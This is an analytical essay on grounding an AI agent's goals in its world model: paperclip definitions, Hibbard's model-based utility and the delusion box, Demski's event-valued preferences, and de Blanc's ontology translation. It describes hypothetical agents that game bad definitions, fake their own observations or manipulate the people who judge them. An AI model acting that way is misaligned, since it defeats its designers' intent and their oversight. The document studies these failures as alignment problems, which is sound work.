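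The mirror case is different because the agent leaves the definition alone, but the definition is bad. If it counts images of paperclips, the agent can satisfy it with a mirrored box. Counting pieces of steel wire bent into the right shape is better, but without a minimum size, the agent can make tiny paperclips. A gram of steel makes roughly one ordinary paperclip, but if the agent shrinks every length by a factor of 1,000, it makes a billion, because each needs only a billionth of the steel. The skeptic mentions quark-sized paperclips as something people would take for granted that they did not want. The programmer can add a minimum length, but then the agent will probably make every paperclip exactly that long, out of the thinnest wire that still counts.

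The skeptic is right that a formal definition is likely to have unintended solutions, but this is not evidence that the agent's goal is about a model of the world. An agent that turns a planet into microscopic loops of steel has changed the world, and it would not accept a picture of the loops instead. It values something close to Yudkowsky's squiggles. Whether that is close enough to paperclips depends on how well the definition matches the English word.

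### A wing in a fluid simulator

The skeptic's alternative is to give the program a goal inside a model that people already understand. For example, a program that designs aircraft wings can use a fluid simulator to calculate the lift and drag of any shape. It makes a small change to a shape, keeps the change if the wing performs better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. An engineer then builds a real wing from the best design.

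This program's goal is a number in the simulator, even if people describe it as optimizing a real wing. To optimize a real wing, it would have to learn a model of the world, find the wing in that model, improve it there and then build it. The program can skip most of this work because the engineers wrote the simulator and know which variable stands for lift. In the same way, the skeptic says, a program could find cures for imaginary diseases while people make sure that those diseases match real ones. The skeptic considers values about the real world very difficult or impossible to define, unnecessary for work of this kind, and essential to the scenarios in which an AI destroys humanity. If all this is correct, designers should leave such values out.

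In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) describes a similar contrast between a self-driving car and an imagined corporate AI. People designed most of the car's model of its environment, and this model cannot express an action that would manipulate or threaten humanity. The corporate AI talks to everyone through electronic companions and learns a detailed model of human society. People could not understand this model or design safeguards into it as they do for the car. The wing program is like the car, but Hibbard expects future AI systems to be more like the corporate AI. If he is right, the skeptic's method would cover only some of the systems people will build.

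A goal inside a simulator does not guarantee safety. The skeptic acknowledged that someone could take a program that searches for deadly viruses in a simulation and connect it to a laboratory that makes them. The program would have no goal about real people, but it could still kill them.

Another difficulty, raised by a commenter, is that a program of this kind has no reason to care whether its model is accurate. Suppose the engineers enter an air density of 0.9 kilograms per cubic metre when the true figure is 1.2. The program then designs a wing for thin air. Even if the program notices the mistake, correcting it would not improve anything the program values. The engineers therefore have to find every error themselves, including errors in subjects that the program understands better than they do.

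The skeptic answered that the program can search for the code that best predicts all its input data. If someone has falsified the data, the best code will include a model of the falsification. This works when the falsification leaves traces, such as one instrument disagreeing with the others. If every instrument consistently reads too low, the simplest code will probably describe thin air rather than falsified readings.

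Even if the search succeeds, the code it finds has no labelled variables. The engineers could ask for more lift because their own simulator had a variable for it, but here someone has to find the wing in the code before anyone can ask for a better one. The skeptic's answer therefore brings back the grounding problem that the simulator was supposed to avoid.

The skeptic suspected that people also value states of an internal model. In this account, people find a mismatch between the model and their senses unpleasant, so they learn to keep the model accurate, and they call this caring about the world. The skeptic's evidence was that people who tell themselves they value real paperclips may still procrastinate. This is weak evidence, since people also put off things that would make them feel better. Another commenter largely accepted the account but noted that the most accurate model is not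 always the most rewarding, since a person may do better by sharing a false belief with their tribe.

Even if the account is correct, it describes only human motivation. Engineers have succeeded without using values about the real world, but that does not show that a utility function for paperclips is impossible.

### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* suggests a course between valuing observations and starting from a model that people wrote. Let h be the agent's history of actions and observations so far. The agent first infers a model from h, choosing the program q with the largest value of

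P(h | q) · 2^−|q|,

where P(h | q) is the probability that q gives to the observations, given the actions, and |q| is the length of q in bits. This favours short programs that predict the history well. If λ is the chosen program, the agent then calculates the utility of the history from λ's internal states:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, λ) · U(z).

The sum runs over all sequences z of internal states that λ could have gone through, and U(z) is the number of paperclips in z. The agent still learns everything from its observations, but it looks for paperclips in its explanation of those observations.

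The difference matters when an agent can control what it sees. To study this, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau introduced the delusion box in 2011, a device that sits between the agent and its environment and can replace the agent's observations with any others. They considered an agent that maximizes reward, one that seeks a goal it recognizes by its observations, one that tries to predict its observations correctly, and one that tries to gain knowledge of its environment. The first three have an incentive to use the box, but the knowledge-seeking agent does not, because observations it has arranged for itself teach it nothing about the environment.

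Suppose a warehouse contains 40 paperclips and the agent's camera shows all of them. The agent can spend the day making ten more, or it can program the box to show 1,000. If it values the number of paperclips in the image, it compares 50 with 1,000 and uses the box. If it uses Hibbard's definition, the history that would follow from using the box includes the earlier images of 40 paperclips and the action that programmed the box. The best explanation of that history is that the warehouse still holds 40 paperclips and the box is hiding them. The agent therefore compares 50 with 40 and makes the ten paperclips.

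Hibbard argues on these grounds that model-based utility functions avoid self-delusion. They remove the incentive to create a delusion, but they don't protect an agent from one that already exists. If someone had put the box in front of the camera before the agent's first observation and the box had left no traces, the agent would infer a warehouse with 1,000 paperclips.

An agent may also use a delusion box by accident. A proof posted on LessWrong concerns agents that keep every program consistent with their history and have a separate utility function for each. It assumes that the designers have identified the programs in which an action builds a delusion box and have given that outcome no value. Such an agent will take the action only if the action is useful enough in other likely programs, where it does something else. For example, suppose a lever has a 1/4 chance of starting a machine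 that makes 400 paperclips and a 3/4 chance of switching on a delusion box. Pulling it yields 100 paperclips on average, so if the alternative is to make 60 by hand, the agent should pull the lever, even though it will probably end up looking at false images.

The accompanying analysis shows that any preferences such an agent has about environments can be rewritten as a utility function on histories, which makes the dispute about maps look less sharp. The rewritten function gives each history the average of the utilities that the programs assign to it, weighted by each program's probability given that history. In the example of the screen and the warehouse, a function on histories that assigns 100 to the full-warehouse image and 200 to the dark camera leads to the same choice as counting paperclips in each world, because these are the expected numbers of paperclips.

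An observer who saw only the agent's choices could therefore describe it as valuing paperclips or as valuing a complicated function of its observations, which gives the skeptic some support. But that function is no easier to write, because the designer obtains it by first counting the paperclips in every program and then averaging the counts with weights that nobody can compute exactly.

Hibbard's definition also differs from that average in using only the best model. In the same example, the best model is the shorter program, the one with the screen, so leaving things alone has a utility of 0. If another action would certainly produce 50 paperclips, Hibbard's agent takes it, but an agent that averages over both programs prefers to leave things alone, which has an expected utility of 100. Using a single model makes the definition easier to apply, but the agent then ignores unlikely possibilities,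 even important ones.

The largest gap is in U. Hibbard's formula does not define how to recognize paperclips in λ's internal states, and leaves this to specifications that the designer writes in advance. In the 2011 paper, Hibbard accepts that these specifications are assumptions about the environment and that the approach will not work in an arbitrary one, but he expects them to work for agents that people design to act in the physical world. This is plausible for a thermostat or a self-driving car, but harder to reconcile with his book, where he expects future systems to learn models more complex than any human mental model.

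Even perfect specifications could fail because of how the agent chooses its model. The formula rewards a program for predicting observations, and a good predictor may leave out things the agent cares about. If the warehouse contains a sealed crate that never affects any observation, a shorter program can omit the crate's contents without predicting any worse. The agent would then find no paperclips in the crate, whatever was in it. A LessWrong commenter generalized this objection to worlds at least as complex as the agent, where it may be that none of the agent's hypotheses contains the true state of the environment. The agent then evaluates approximations selected for their accuracy about sensory input, and there is no reason to expect them to be equally accurate about utility.

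Hibbard argues that no set of rules can adequately describe human values and that an agent should learn them statistically from people. An agent could likewise learn what counts as a paperclip from people's judgments. But it might then find it easier to change those judgments than to make paperclips, for instance by persuading everyone that pebbles are paperclips. Hibbard calls the corresponding problem for human values corrupting the reward generator. His remedy is a utility function with three arguments, which evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. If the agent evaluates next year's warehouse by the judgments people make today, it gains nothing by persuading them later. But it must first identify the people and their judgments in its learned model, and people are no easier to define in terms of particles than paperclips are.

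## The view that value belongs to events, not complete worlds

In all the proposals so far, the agent calculates the number of paperclips from something more basic, such as an execution history or the internal states of a learned program. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) argues that an agent can instead assign a value directly to the event "there are more than a million paperclips", even without a complete description of any world in which that event happens. Demski keeps probabilities and expected values and gives up only the utility function over worlds.

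### Reductive utility

Demski criticizes a view he calls reductive utility. According to this view, the world consists of some basic stuff, such as quarks or vibrating strings, and a possible world is one complete arrangement of it. A list of which statements about the basic stuff are true and which are false determines everything else, and utility is a computable function of that list.

The statements on the list are supposed to be logically independent, so the list can't include "There is a paperclip in this box", which follows from statements about where the particles are. The utility function must therefore contain its own paperclip detector, just as a utility function for beauty would have to contain a beauty detector. The view also implies that an agent that knew every physical fact could have no doubts about value, such as whether a half-bent wire counts as a paperclip.

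A program that calculates utility receives the world as an infinite string of bits, along with a margin of error, and must print a number within that margin after finitely many steps. It can read only part of the string, so the unread bits can't change the utility much. The glider maximizer's discounted count passes this test, since the cells up to step 200, about 10.8 million bits, determine it to within 0.002. Taken literally, Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer, the field's standard example, fails if the universe can last forever. Even after a billion years without a paperclip, a million could still appear later, and without a discount they would count in full.

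People usually want the utility function to be computable because the agent has to use it. A commenter on Demski's post answered that people often pursue goals they can't evaluate. A general can prefer the plan that makes victory more likely without calculating its probability. Demski replied that a system that learns such shortcuts from feedback, as the Go program AlphaGo does, still has to evaluate utility at some point, so computability is an easy assumption to make.

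It is unclear whether anyone holds the whole view. Demski had encountered it only in conversation, and he later wrote that he had included computability to make several separate points at once. He called the result "a false dichotomy for illustration". Someone can reject the computability requirement and still think that utility is a function of complete physical worlds.

### Values for events

Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who developed it in the 1960s. Demski credits Jeffrey with most of the insights in his post.

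In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, an event is any proposition the agent can entertain. If A and B are events, so are "A and B", "A or B" and "not A". The framework starts with events, whereas textbook probability theory starts with worlds and defines an event as a set of them. A world would be an event so specific that nothing could be added to it. The framework doesn't need worlds, and its standard axioms rule them out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, an agent can always split an event further by asking how some coin would land. "There are more than a million paperclips" splits into a version with heads and a version with tails, and each of these splits again with the next toss.

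Paperclips and quarks therefore have the same status for the agent, which infers both from experience and can have beliefs and preferences about either. Demski finds this closer to how people think. He doubts that humans have even an approximate utility function, but finds it easy to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

Each event A that the agent considers possible has a probability P(A) and a value V(A). If A and B can't both happen, the values must satisfy

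V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Let A be "there are between one and two million paperclips", with probability 0.3 and value 1.5. Let B be "there are more than two million", with probability 0.1 and value 4. The event "there are more than a million paperclips" then has value (0.3 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 4) / 0.4 = 2.125. This is between 1.5 and 4, and closer to 1.5 because A is more likely.

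B's value of 4 is itself an average. Perhaps B happens either because a second factory opens, with probability 0.04 and value 7, or in some other way, with probability 0.06 and value 2. The average is then (0.28 + 0.12) / 0.1 = 4. The agent can keep splitting events for as long as the details seem worth considering. It can start with the value of an event such as B, and the rule only requires its values to be consistent with each other, whereas on the reductive view it would start with the utility of every world and calculate 2.125 from those.

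Actions are events too, so "I will bend this wire" has a probability and a value, just as "it will rain" does. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a later defence of the framework, argues that treating actions as events is an advantage for agents that are part of the world they reason about. It argues for a second advantage, that the agent ranks only events it considers possible. By contrast, the older framework of the statistician Leonard Savage separates acts from states of the world and requires preferences over every way of pairing states with consequences, including an absurd act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

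However, leaving out impossible events is hard to reconcile with UDT. A UDT agent pays in the counterfactual mugging only because it still counts the tails world after seeing heads.

Bolker proved that preferences among events can be represented by some P and V if they satisfy a few conditions. The most distinctive condition is that "A or B" never ranks above both A and B or below both. But different pairs of P and V can represent the same preferences. Suppose that only the number of paperclips affects value, and that an agent gives "many paperclips" probability 1/2 and value 1, and "few paperclips" probability 1/2 and value −1. If "many" instead had probability 3/4 and value 2/3, and "few" had probability 1/4 and value −2, any event that had value v would now have value v/(1 + v/2). This rises whenever v rises, so the agent would rank all events the same way. An observer who knew only these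 preferences could not tell whether the agent thinks the two events are equally likely or that "many" is three times as likely as "few".

This matters to economists who want to infer beliefs from choices. The philosopher James Joyce thinks it is appropriate, since reasonable conditions on preferences alone shouldn't determine a person's beliefs. It matters less to the designer of a paperclip maximizer, who would choose P and V directly.

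### The button that never gets pressed

Demski's main example of a preference that reductive utility excludes is the procrastination paradox. An agent can press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whenever that happens, and never pressing it is worth −10. On day 1, the agent loses nothing by waiting, because pressing on day 2 is worth just as much. The same is true on every later day, but an agent that always waits ends up with −10.

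A string of bits can represent each history, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. Suppose the agent presses on day 10 in one history, day 100 in the next, day 1,000 in the next, and so on. These histories match the all-zero history for longer and longer, so they approach it as a limit. Each has utility 10, but the all-zero history has utility −10, so the utility function is discontinuous there.

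This utility function is also uncomputable. Suppose a program could calculate it to within 1. Given the all-zero history, the program would have to stop at some point, perhaps after reading 5,000 bits, and print a number near −10. But the history in which the agent presses the button on day 5,001 starts with the same 5,000 bits, so the program would print the same number for that history, even though its utility is 10.

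Kosoy had discussed the paradox five years earlier in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, in a version where pressing is worth 1 and never pressing is worth 0. She blames the utility function and proposes to allow only upper semicontinuous ones. If a sequence of histories approaches a limit, the utility of the limit must be at least as high as the value their utilities approach. The button function violates this condition because utility drops from 1 to 0 at the limit. Kosoy claims that her condition resolves the paradox in a precise mathematical sense, but she omits the proof.

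Her condition is weaker than computability. Every computable function is continuous and so satisfies it, but the condition also allows upward jumps. In the comments, Kosoy gives the example of a person whose utility for living T years is 1 − e^(−T/τ), where τ is a constant, and whose utility for living forever is 2. The utility of a finite life approaches 1 as T grows, then jumps to 2 for an endless life. Oddly, the condition allows an agent to want there never to be a paperclip, but not to want at least one to exist at some time. The first goal has utility 1 if no paperclip ever appears and 0 otherwise, so utility jumps up at the limit of ever later paperclips. The second is the button function with a paperclip in place of the button.

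The condition guarantees that a best history exists. Suppose waiting has a benefit, so that pressing on day n is worth 10 − 10/n. Day 1 is worth 0, day 2 is worth 5, day 100 is worth 9.9, and never pressing is still worth −10. Whatever day the agent picks, the next one is better, so no choice is best. Under Kosoy's condition, never pressing would have to be worth at least 10, so the agent could wait forever. This removes the paradox only by replacing the original preference with a different one.

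Demski would rather keep the preference. In his treatment, the agent only needs a probability that it will ever press the button, which it updates each day. It never evaluates a whole history. If it starts with probability 1/2 of never pressing, 1/4 of pressing on day 1, 1/8 of pressing on day 2, and so on, the initial value of its situation is 0. After n days without a press, the probability that it will ever press is 1/(1 + 2^n).

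| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Value of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

Simple arithmetic gives every number in the table, although no program can compute the utility function on whole histories. The values also don't jump, since they approach −10, the value of never pressing. Since pressing now is worth 10, the agent presses on day 1.

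Demski says that this doesn't solve the paradox and shows only that an agent can update such a preference coherently. The hard part is that an agent may be unable to work out what it will do later. To address this, he uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. The agent may revise its expectations however it likes, so long as nobody can too easily construct a set of bets that exploits them. It needs only an uncertain quantity whose expected value it keeps revising, not a utility function.

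Such an agent still presses the simple button. But if waiting has a real benefit, it may wait forever while staying confident that it will stop one day. Logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about whether an endless process ever stops, and the agent's mistaken belief is consistent. Demski regards this as an alignment problem, because people watching the agent might want to tell it to press the button now. He left the question of how they could give it such feedback for later work.

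So neither treatment gives an agent that has the original preference and reliably acts on it. Kosoy's condition seems better for a designer who is free to choose the goal. Demski wants to avoid ruling out preferences that humans may have, and a designer who wants to represent those preferences can't choose them for convenience.

### Doubts about the change of framework

Kosoy later reviewed Demski's post and found the framework interesting but the case for it weak. She asks whether anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, given how little researchers understand even computable ones. She also doubts that the framework handles uncomputable functions as easily as the table suggests.

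Her counterexample changes only the probabilities. Suppose that coin flips select a random program at the beginning of time, and the button gets pressed on day n if and only if that program halts after n steps. Anyone can find out what happens on day n by running the program for n steps. But the probability that the button ever gets pressed is now the probability that a random program halts, which is an uncomputable number called Chaitin's constant, or Ω. The value of the situation at the start is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, so it is uncomputable too. An agent can approach Ω from below by running more programs for longer, but it has no general way to work out how close it is.

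This is a serious objection because the Solomonoff measure is built from random programs. An agent that uses it to weigh worlds should expect to encounter probabilities like Ω, and Demski's simple fractions are the special case. Demski could answer that logical induction is meant to provide improving estimates when exact values can't be computed. Kosoy knew of this answer and was not convinced.

Another critic, in the comments, thought Demski had made the button look difficult by choosing a bad model. The commenter wrote that nobody evaluates utility on quarks and that the designer decides what counts as a world. If only the button matters, the two worlds "pressed" and "never pressed" are enough, and a utility function on them is trivially computable. Demski replied that the agent sees the button one day at a time, so a model with only two worlds can't represent what it observes. The commenter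 answered that the agent's probabilities can account for the observations, and that Demski's framework also needs those probabilities.

The commenter also suggested that utility functions might be the more general of the two, but Demski seems to have the better argument here. Given probabilities and utilities for worlds, one can calculate the expected utility of each event and use it as that event's value, subject to some technical conditions. Demski had heard that a conversion in the other direction also exists, though the result doesn't show how to carry it out. The commenter accepted that utility functions are not more general. Demski conceded that his post had not really argued against them, but had offered an alternative, possibly a more useful one, to one particular view that includes them.

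### What fixes the meaning of an event

The grounding problem remains even if "there are more than a million paperclips" can be a basic object of preference. The agent no longer has to find paperclips among particles before it can value them, but something still has to make the event about paperclips. The averaging rule can't do this, because it concerns only how the numbers fit together. If someone swapped the words "paperclip" and "staple" everywhere in the agent's list of events and left the numbers alone, the rule would hold exactly as well as before.

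The obvious candidate is the agent's probabilities. Suppose two agents both assign the value 10 to M, "the warehouse holds a million paperclips". One becomes almost certain of M whenever its camera shows a full warehouse, even if it knows that it has just put a picture in front of the lens. The other gives M a low probability in that case. The first agent will therefore put up the picture, and the second won't. They value an event with the same name, but only the second could be said to value paperclips. The designer has to get these conditional probabilities right, including for situations nobody has imagined. The paperclip detector that reductive utility puts in the utility function is now in the agent's beliefs, as it is in the commenter's model with two worlds.

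Valuing events does help when the agent's theory of physics changes. If de Blanc's temperature agent valued the event "this region is at 20 degrees", it could keep that event and its value after learning quantum mechanics. It would add events about quantum states and work out how likely the old event is given each new one. Kosoy agrees with Demski that such changes are a real problem for utility functions on physical states, but she thinks the framework offers at most a hint of a solution. A full solution would need to specify what language the agent builds its events from and how observations change their values, and include a proof that the resulting agent behaves well. She adds that giving up utility functions isn't necessary, since *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* addresses the same problem while keeping them, though it imposes a restriction that she considers its main drawback.

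The gap she points to is large. Suppose the agent has always assigned the value 10 to "there are more than a million paperclips", and then first thinks of paperclips too small to see. It now splits the event into a version with ordinary paperclips, with 99.9% of the probability, and a version with microscopic ones, with 0.1%. If both versions are worth 10, the average is 10. If the microscopic version is worth 0 and the ordinary one 10.01, the average is also 10. The microscopic version could even be worth −1,000, since the ordinary one would then need to be worth only about 11.01. The old value therefore puts almost no constraint on the value of microscopic paperclips. That would be harmless if they stayed improbable, but an agent that can make them controls how probable they are. Depending on the values it assigns, it will fill the warehouse with microscopic paperclips or do almost anything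 to avoid that.

A utility function on complete worlds would settle the value of microscopic paperclips in advance, rightly or wrongly. The event view lets the designer postpone the question until the agent thinks of it. Demski thinks this is realistic for human values, because he sees no reason to assume that people ever finish working out what they care about. He imagines an agent that accepts many kinds of feedback along the way, including abstract judgments about what is good. The value a paperclip maximizer assigns to microscopic paperclips would then depend on whom it consults when the question comes up.

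## Can a definition find paperclips in a world model nobody has seen?

The paperclip detector has to keep working after the agent adopts a model that the designer never saw, whether the detector is in the utility function or in the agent's beliefs. It may fail by finding no paperclips in a world full of them, or by finding them everywhere.

Even the field's standard definition is ambiguous under relativity, a theory more than a century old. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer counts the seconds that each paperclip lasts, and Newtonian physics has only one way to count them. In relativity, a paperclip that travels at 60% of the speed of light for 100 seconds by the warehouse clock ages only 80 seconds by a clock attached to it. The original goal fits either clock equally well, but the choice changes what the agent should do. If utility depends on the attached clock, the agent should keep its paperclips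 still, whereas if it depends on the warehouse clock and paperclips rust away after a fixed time by their own clocks, the agent should launch them at enormous speed.

### Carrying a goal from one model to another

To resolve such crises, de Blanc proposes translating the new model into the old one, where the agent already knows what everything is worth. His models have a finite number of hidden states, which the agent never observes directly. At every step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state determines the probabilities of the next observation. The agent keeps the same possible actions and observations when it replaces its model, so they connect the old model to the new one.

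The procedure looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state s is then an average of old utilities,

U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o),

where the sum runs over all old states o.

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second map, ψ, from the old states to the new ones, and tests whether each model can stand in for the other. Starting from a state of the new model, he translates it with φ, lets the old model predict the effect of an action, and translates the result back with ψ. This should agree with the new model's own prediction. He applies the same test in the other direction and also compares the observations that the two models predict. In symbols, he looks for the maps that minimize

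Σ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

The sum runs over all actions x. T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the old and new models' tables of transition probabilities for action x, and A₀ and A₁ are their tables of observation probabilities. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and made small changes until none improved them. The table shows the best map from ten runs and two goals translated with it. The first is the original goal, and the second, added here for comparison, makes the old squares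 worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility, original goal | Utility, graded goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The translation preserves the original goal, and the agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor. The translation is less accurate in the middle of the corridor. An agent on square 3 that moves right should reach square 4, but a prediction that goes through the four-square model and back gives square 4 a probability of only 36%, with 50% for square 5 and 14% for square 3.

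A critic on LessWrong had two complaints about this method. The first was that the agent should not have to construct φ at all, because the evidence for a new theory usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with a rule for adding velocities. The second was that the translated goal can jump in steps when it should rise smoothly. Suppose a line with ten positions, worth 0 to 9, turns out to have a hundred, and φ assigns each block of ten new positions to one old position. The agent then gains nothing by moving from position 11 to position 19, but gains a whole unit by moving from 19 to 20. The critic suggested choosing the most plausible utility function whose average over each block equals the old value, and thought the designer should define what makes a utility function plausible.

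A reply pointed out that φ gives probabilities, so utilities can change gradually. This works only partly in the corridor, because under the graded goal the four steps from left to right gain 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, rather than an equal 0.75 each.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is not practical for large models. The method can also confuse objects that the agent has no way to tell apart. Suppose the old model contains a sealed crate with either a paperclip or a staple inside, and no action or observation ever depends on which. Swapping these two states in the maps leaves the total disagreement unchanged, so the method may transfer the paperclip's value to the staple.

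### Diamonds made of classical atoms

De Blanc's agent at least notices that its model has changed, whereas an agent that can only consider models of one kind never does. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, illustrates this with an agent that wants as much diamond as possible. The entry defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. This is much more precise than any definition of a paperclip, and the agent has unlimited computing power, so neither a vague definition nor slow hardware can explain a failure.

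Suppose the programmers know only the physics of 1900. In their agent's models, atoms are basic objects, carbon atoms are marked with the number 6, and each atom has a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts every atom marked 6 whose list contains exactly four other atoms marked 6. The agent considers all universes of this kind and no others.

When it sees evidence of nuclear and quantum physics, the agent looks for the simplest universe of classical atoms that would produce the same evidence. According to Arbital, that universe would probably contain an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. Under that hypothesis, a kilogram of real diamond is only a pattern in the computer's memory, so the agent gives it no value. The agent tries to increase the amount of diamond outside the computer, and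 it is hard to say what it would do as a result. It behaves exactly like an agent that believes in quarks but cares only about carbon atoms that have no parts.

The commonsense approach is to redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and count those nuclei. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and says nobody had offered even a candidate formula for it. The new definition also settles questions of value that didn't arise under the old one, such as whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as carbon-12 but has two extra neutrons.

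About 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13. If the definition counts only carbon-12, an atom inside a natural diamond qualifies only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, which has a probability of 0.989^5, or about 95%. The agent would then have a reason to take natural diamonds apart and rebuild them without the carbon-13.

Arbital suggests restricting the agent to models written in a language that can express any physics but that people can also search. A program could then find diamond by its description, for example as things that each bond to four others of the same kind. That description also fits silicon crystals. Also requiring each thing to contain six of each of three smaller things excludes silicon, but it excludes carbon-13 too. Arbital would have the agent ask its programmers about such ambiguities, but the agent would first have to find the programmers, who are also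 made of carbon, in its new model.

A commenter on the entry thought the toy problem created its own difficulty, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamond in it. The commenter considered that approach an obvious dead end. An agent that has learned from its perceptions what a programmer is could presumably use the same kind of learning to recognize programmers under a new theory. This seems right for things the agent keeps seeing, but it helps less with carbon-13, because the agent can't tell from what it learned about ordinary diamonds whether their isotopes matter.

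Paperclips also raise a difficulty that diamonds mostly avoid, because whether an object is a paperclip can depend on its context. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that ontology identification is a family of problems, and separates changes in a model's level of detail from changes in context. Replacing atoms with quarks changes the level of detail. But a bent wire that holds papers together in an office might be an earring somewhere else, with every atom in the same place. A description of the wire alone, at any level of detail, can't distinguish the paperclip from the earring.

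### Paperclips in a drop of water

If a designer allows any decoding to avoid missing paperclips, almost any set of particles will count as a paperclip, because some way of reading them gives the structure of a paperclip.

The mathematician Max Newman made the underlying point against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that all we know about the unperceived world is its structure. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explains sameness of structure with a group of people and a drawing that has a dot for each person and a line between any two dots whose people know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance. But any collection with as many members as the group has that structure under some relation, because we can pair its members with the people and define the relation to match. So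 if we say only that the world has a certain structure under some relation or other, we say only how many things it contains.

A one-gram steel paperclip contains about 10^22 atoms, and so do two drops of water. Suppose we pair each atom in the water with an atom in the paperclip, and call two atoms in the water "linked" whenever their partners are neighbours. The water then has exactly the structure of the paperclip under this relation.

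Newman thought that statements about structure are informative only when they concern a definite relation. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, similarly distinguishes two readings of Russell's view. A theory reduces to a count of objects if it claims only that suitable relations exist, but it has substantial content if it singles out a particular structure of relations. A designer can therefore exclude the water by requiring that linked atoms be close together in space. That works until the agent adopts a physics in which spatial distance is not a basic relation, and then the designer also needs a decoding for distance.

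Adding time and change does not by itself help. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a finite number of states and rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs his argument for machines that take no input. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, since light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. We can divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals and call the rock's states during them s₁ to s₇. Suppose a machine starts with a straight wire, bends it once, bends it again, finishes a paperclip and then stops. If s₁ stands for the straight wire, s₂ for one bend, s₃ for two bends and s₄ to s₇ for the finished paperclip, then the rock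 has gone through the machine's states in the right order, and by this standard it has made a paperclip.

Chalmers replies that one matching sequence of states is not enough to implement a machine, because the transitions also have to be reliable. If a cloud had passed in front of the sun at 12:02, the rock might have entered a state that isn't on Putnam's list, while a real bending machine would still have made its next bend. The physical system also has to reproduce the machine's rules for states that never came up. These may include a rule for a jammed wire, and no state of the rock stands for a jam.

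Chalmers then shows that these requirements are easy to meet. Suppose the rock contains a clock that reliably runs through a series of states and a dial that stays where someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's successive states can stand for the wire, the bends and the paperclip. With the dial at 2, the first clock state can stand for a jam and later ones for whatever should follow it. Every rule of the machine now has a reliable counterpart, including those the rock never uses. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial. Chalmers proves that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

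Chalmers therefore turns to automata whose states have several components, which *Causal Topology* (2019), a blog essay on his theory, describes as an extension of ordinary automata. The Game of Life shows why components help. A list can pair clock readings with the successive states of a 10 × 10 grid without matching any part of the rock to an individual cell. To match the components, the rock would need a hundred separate parts, each of which would change in the right way if its neighbours changed, and an ordinary rock has no such parts. But Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to implement several different complex automata at once, so stricter rules may still leave more than one legitimate decoding.

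Chalmers's reply is also hard to use here because its conditions concern what would have happened otherwise, while a utility function on histories receives only what actually happened. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a finite period, every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, the series of states the automaton goes through on one run. This weaker claim is already a problem for a function that receives only traces.

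### What a penalty on long decodings can do

Some people object that Putnam's groupings of physical states are unnatural, but Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states. Newman's critics faced a similar difficulty. According to *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited*, Newman thought that defenders of Russell would have to fall back on a distinction between "trivial" and "important" relations, which he considered much harder to defend. The essay instead proposes comparing histories and treating a construction as dispensable if it depends on an earlier theory.

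Another way to make the distinction is by description length, counting a decoding as natural if it is short in a given programming language. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* uses this idea when it weights every possible decoding of the universe by its complexity. Kosoy finds the result slightly reminiscent of the dust theory in Greg Egan's fiction, in which the right reading of scattered dust yields whole conscious worlds, but under her weights most such readings count for almost nothing.

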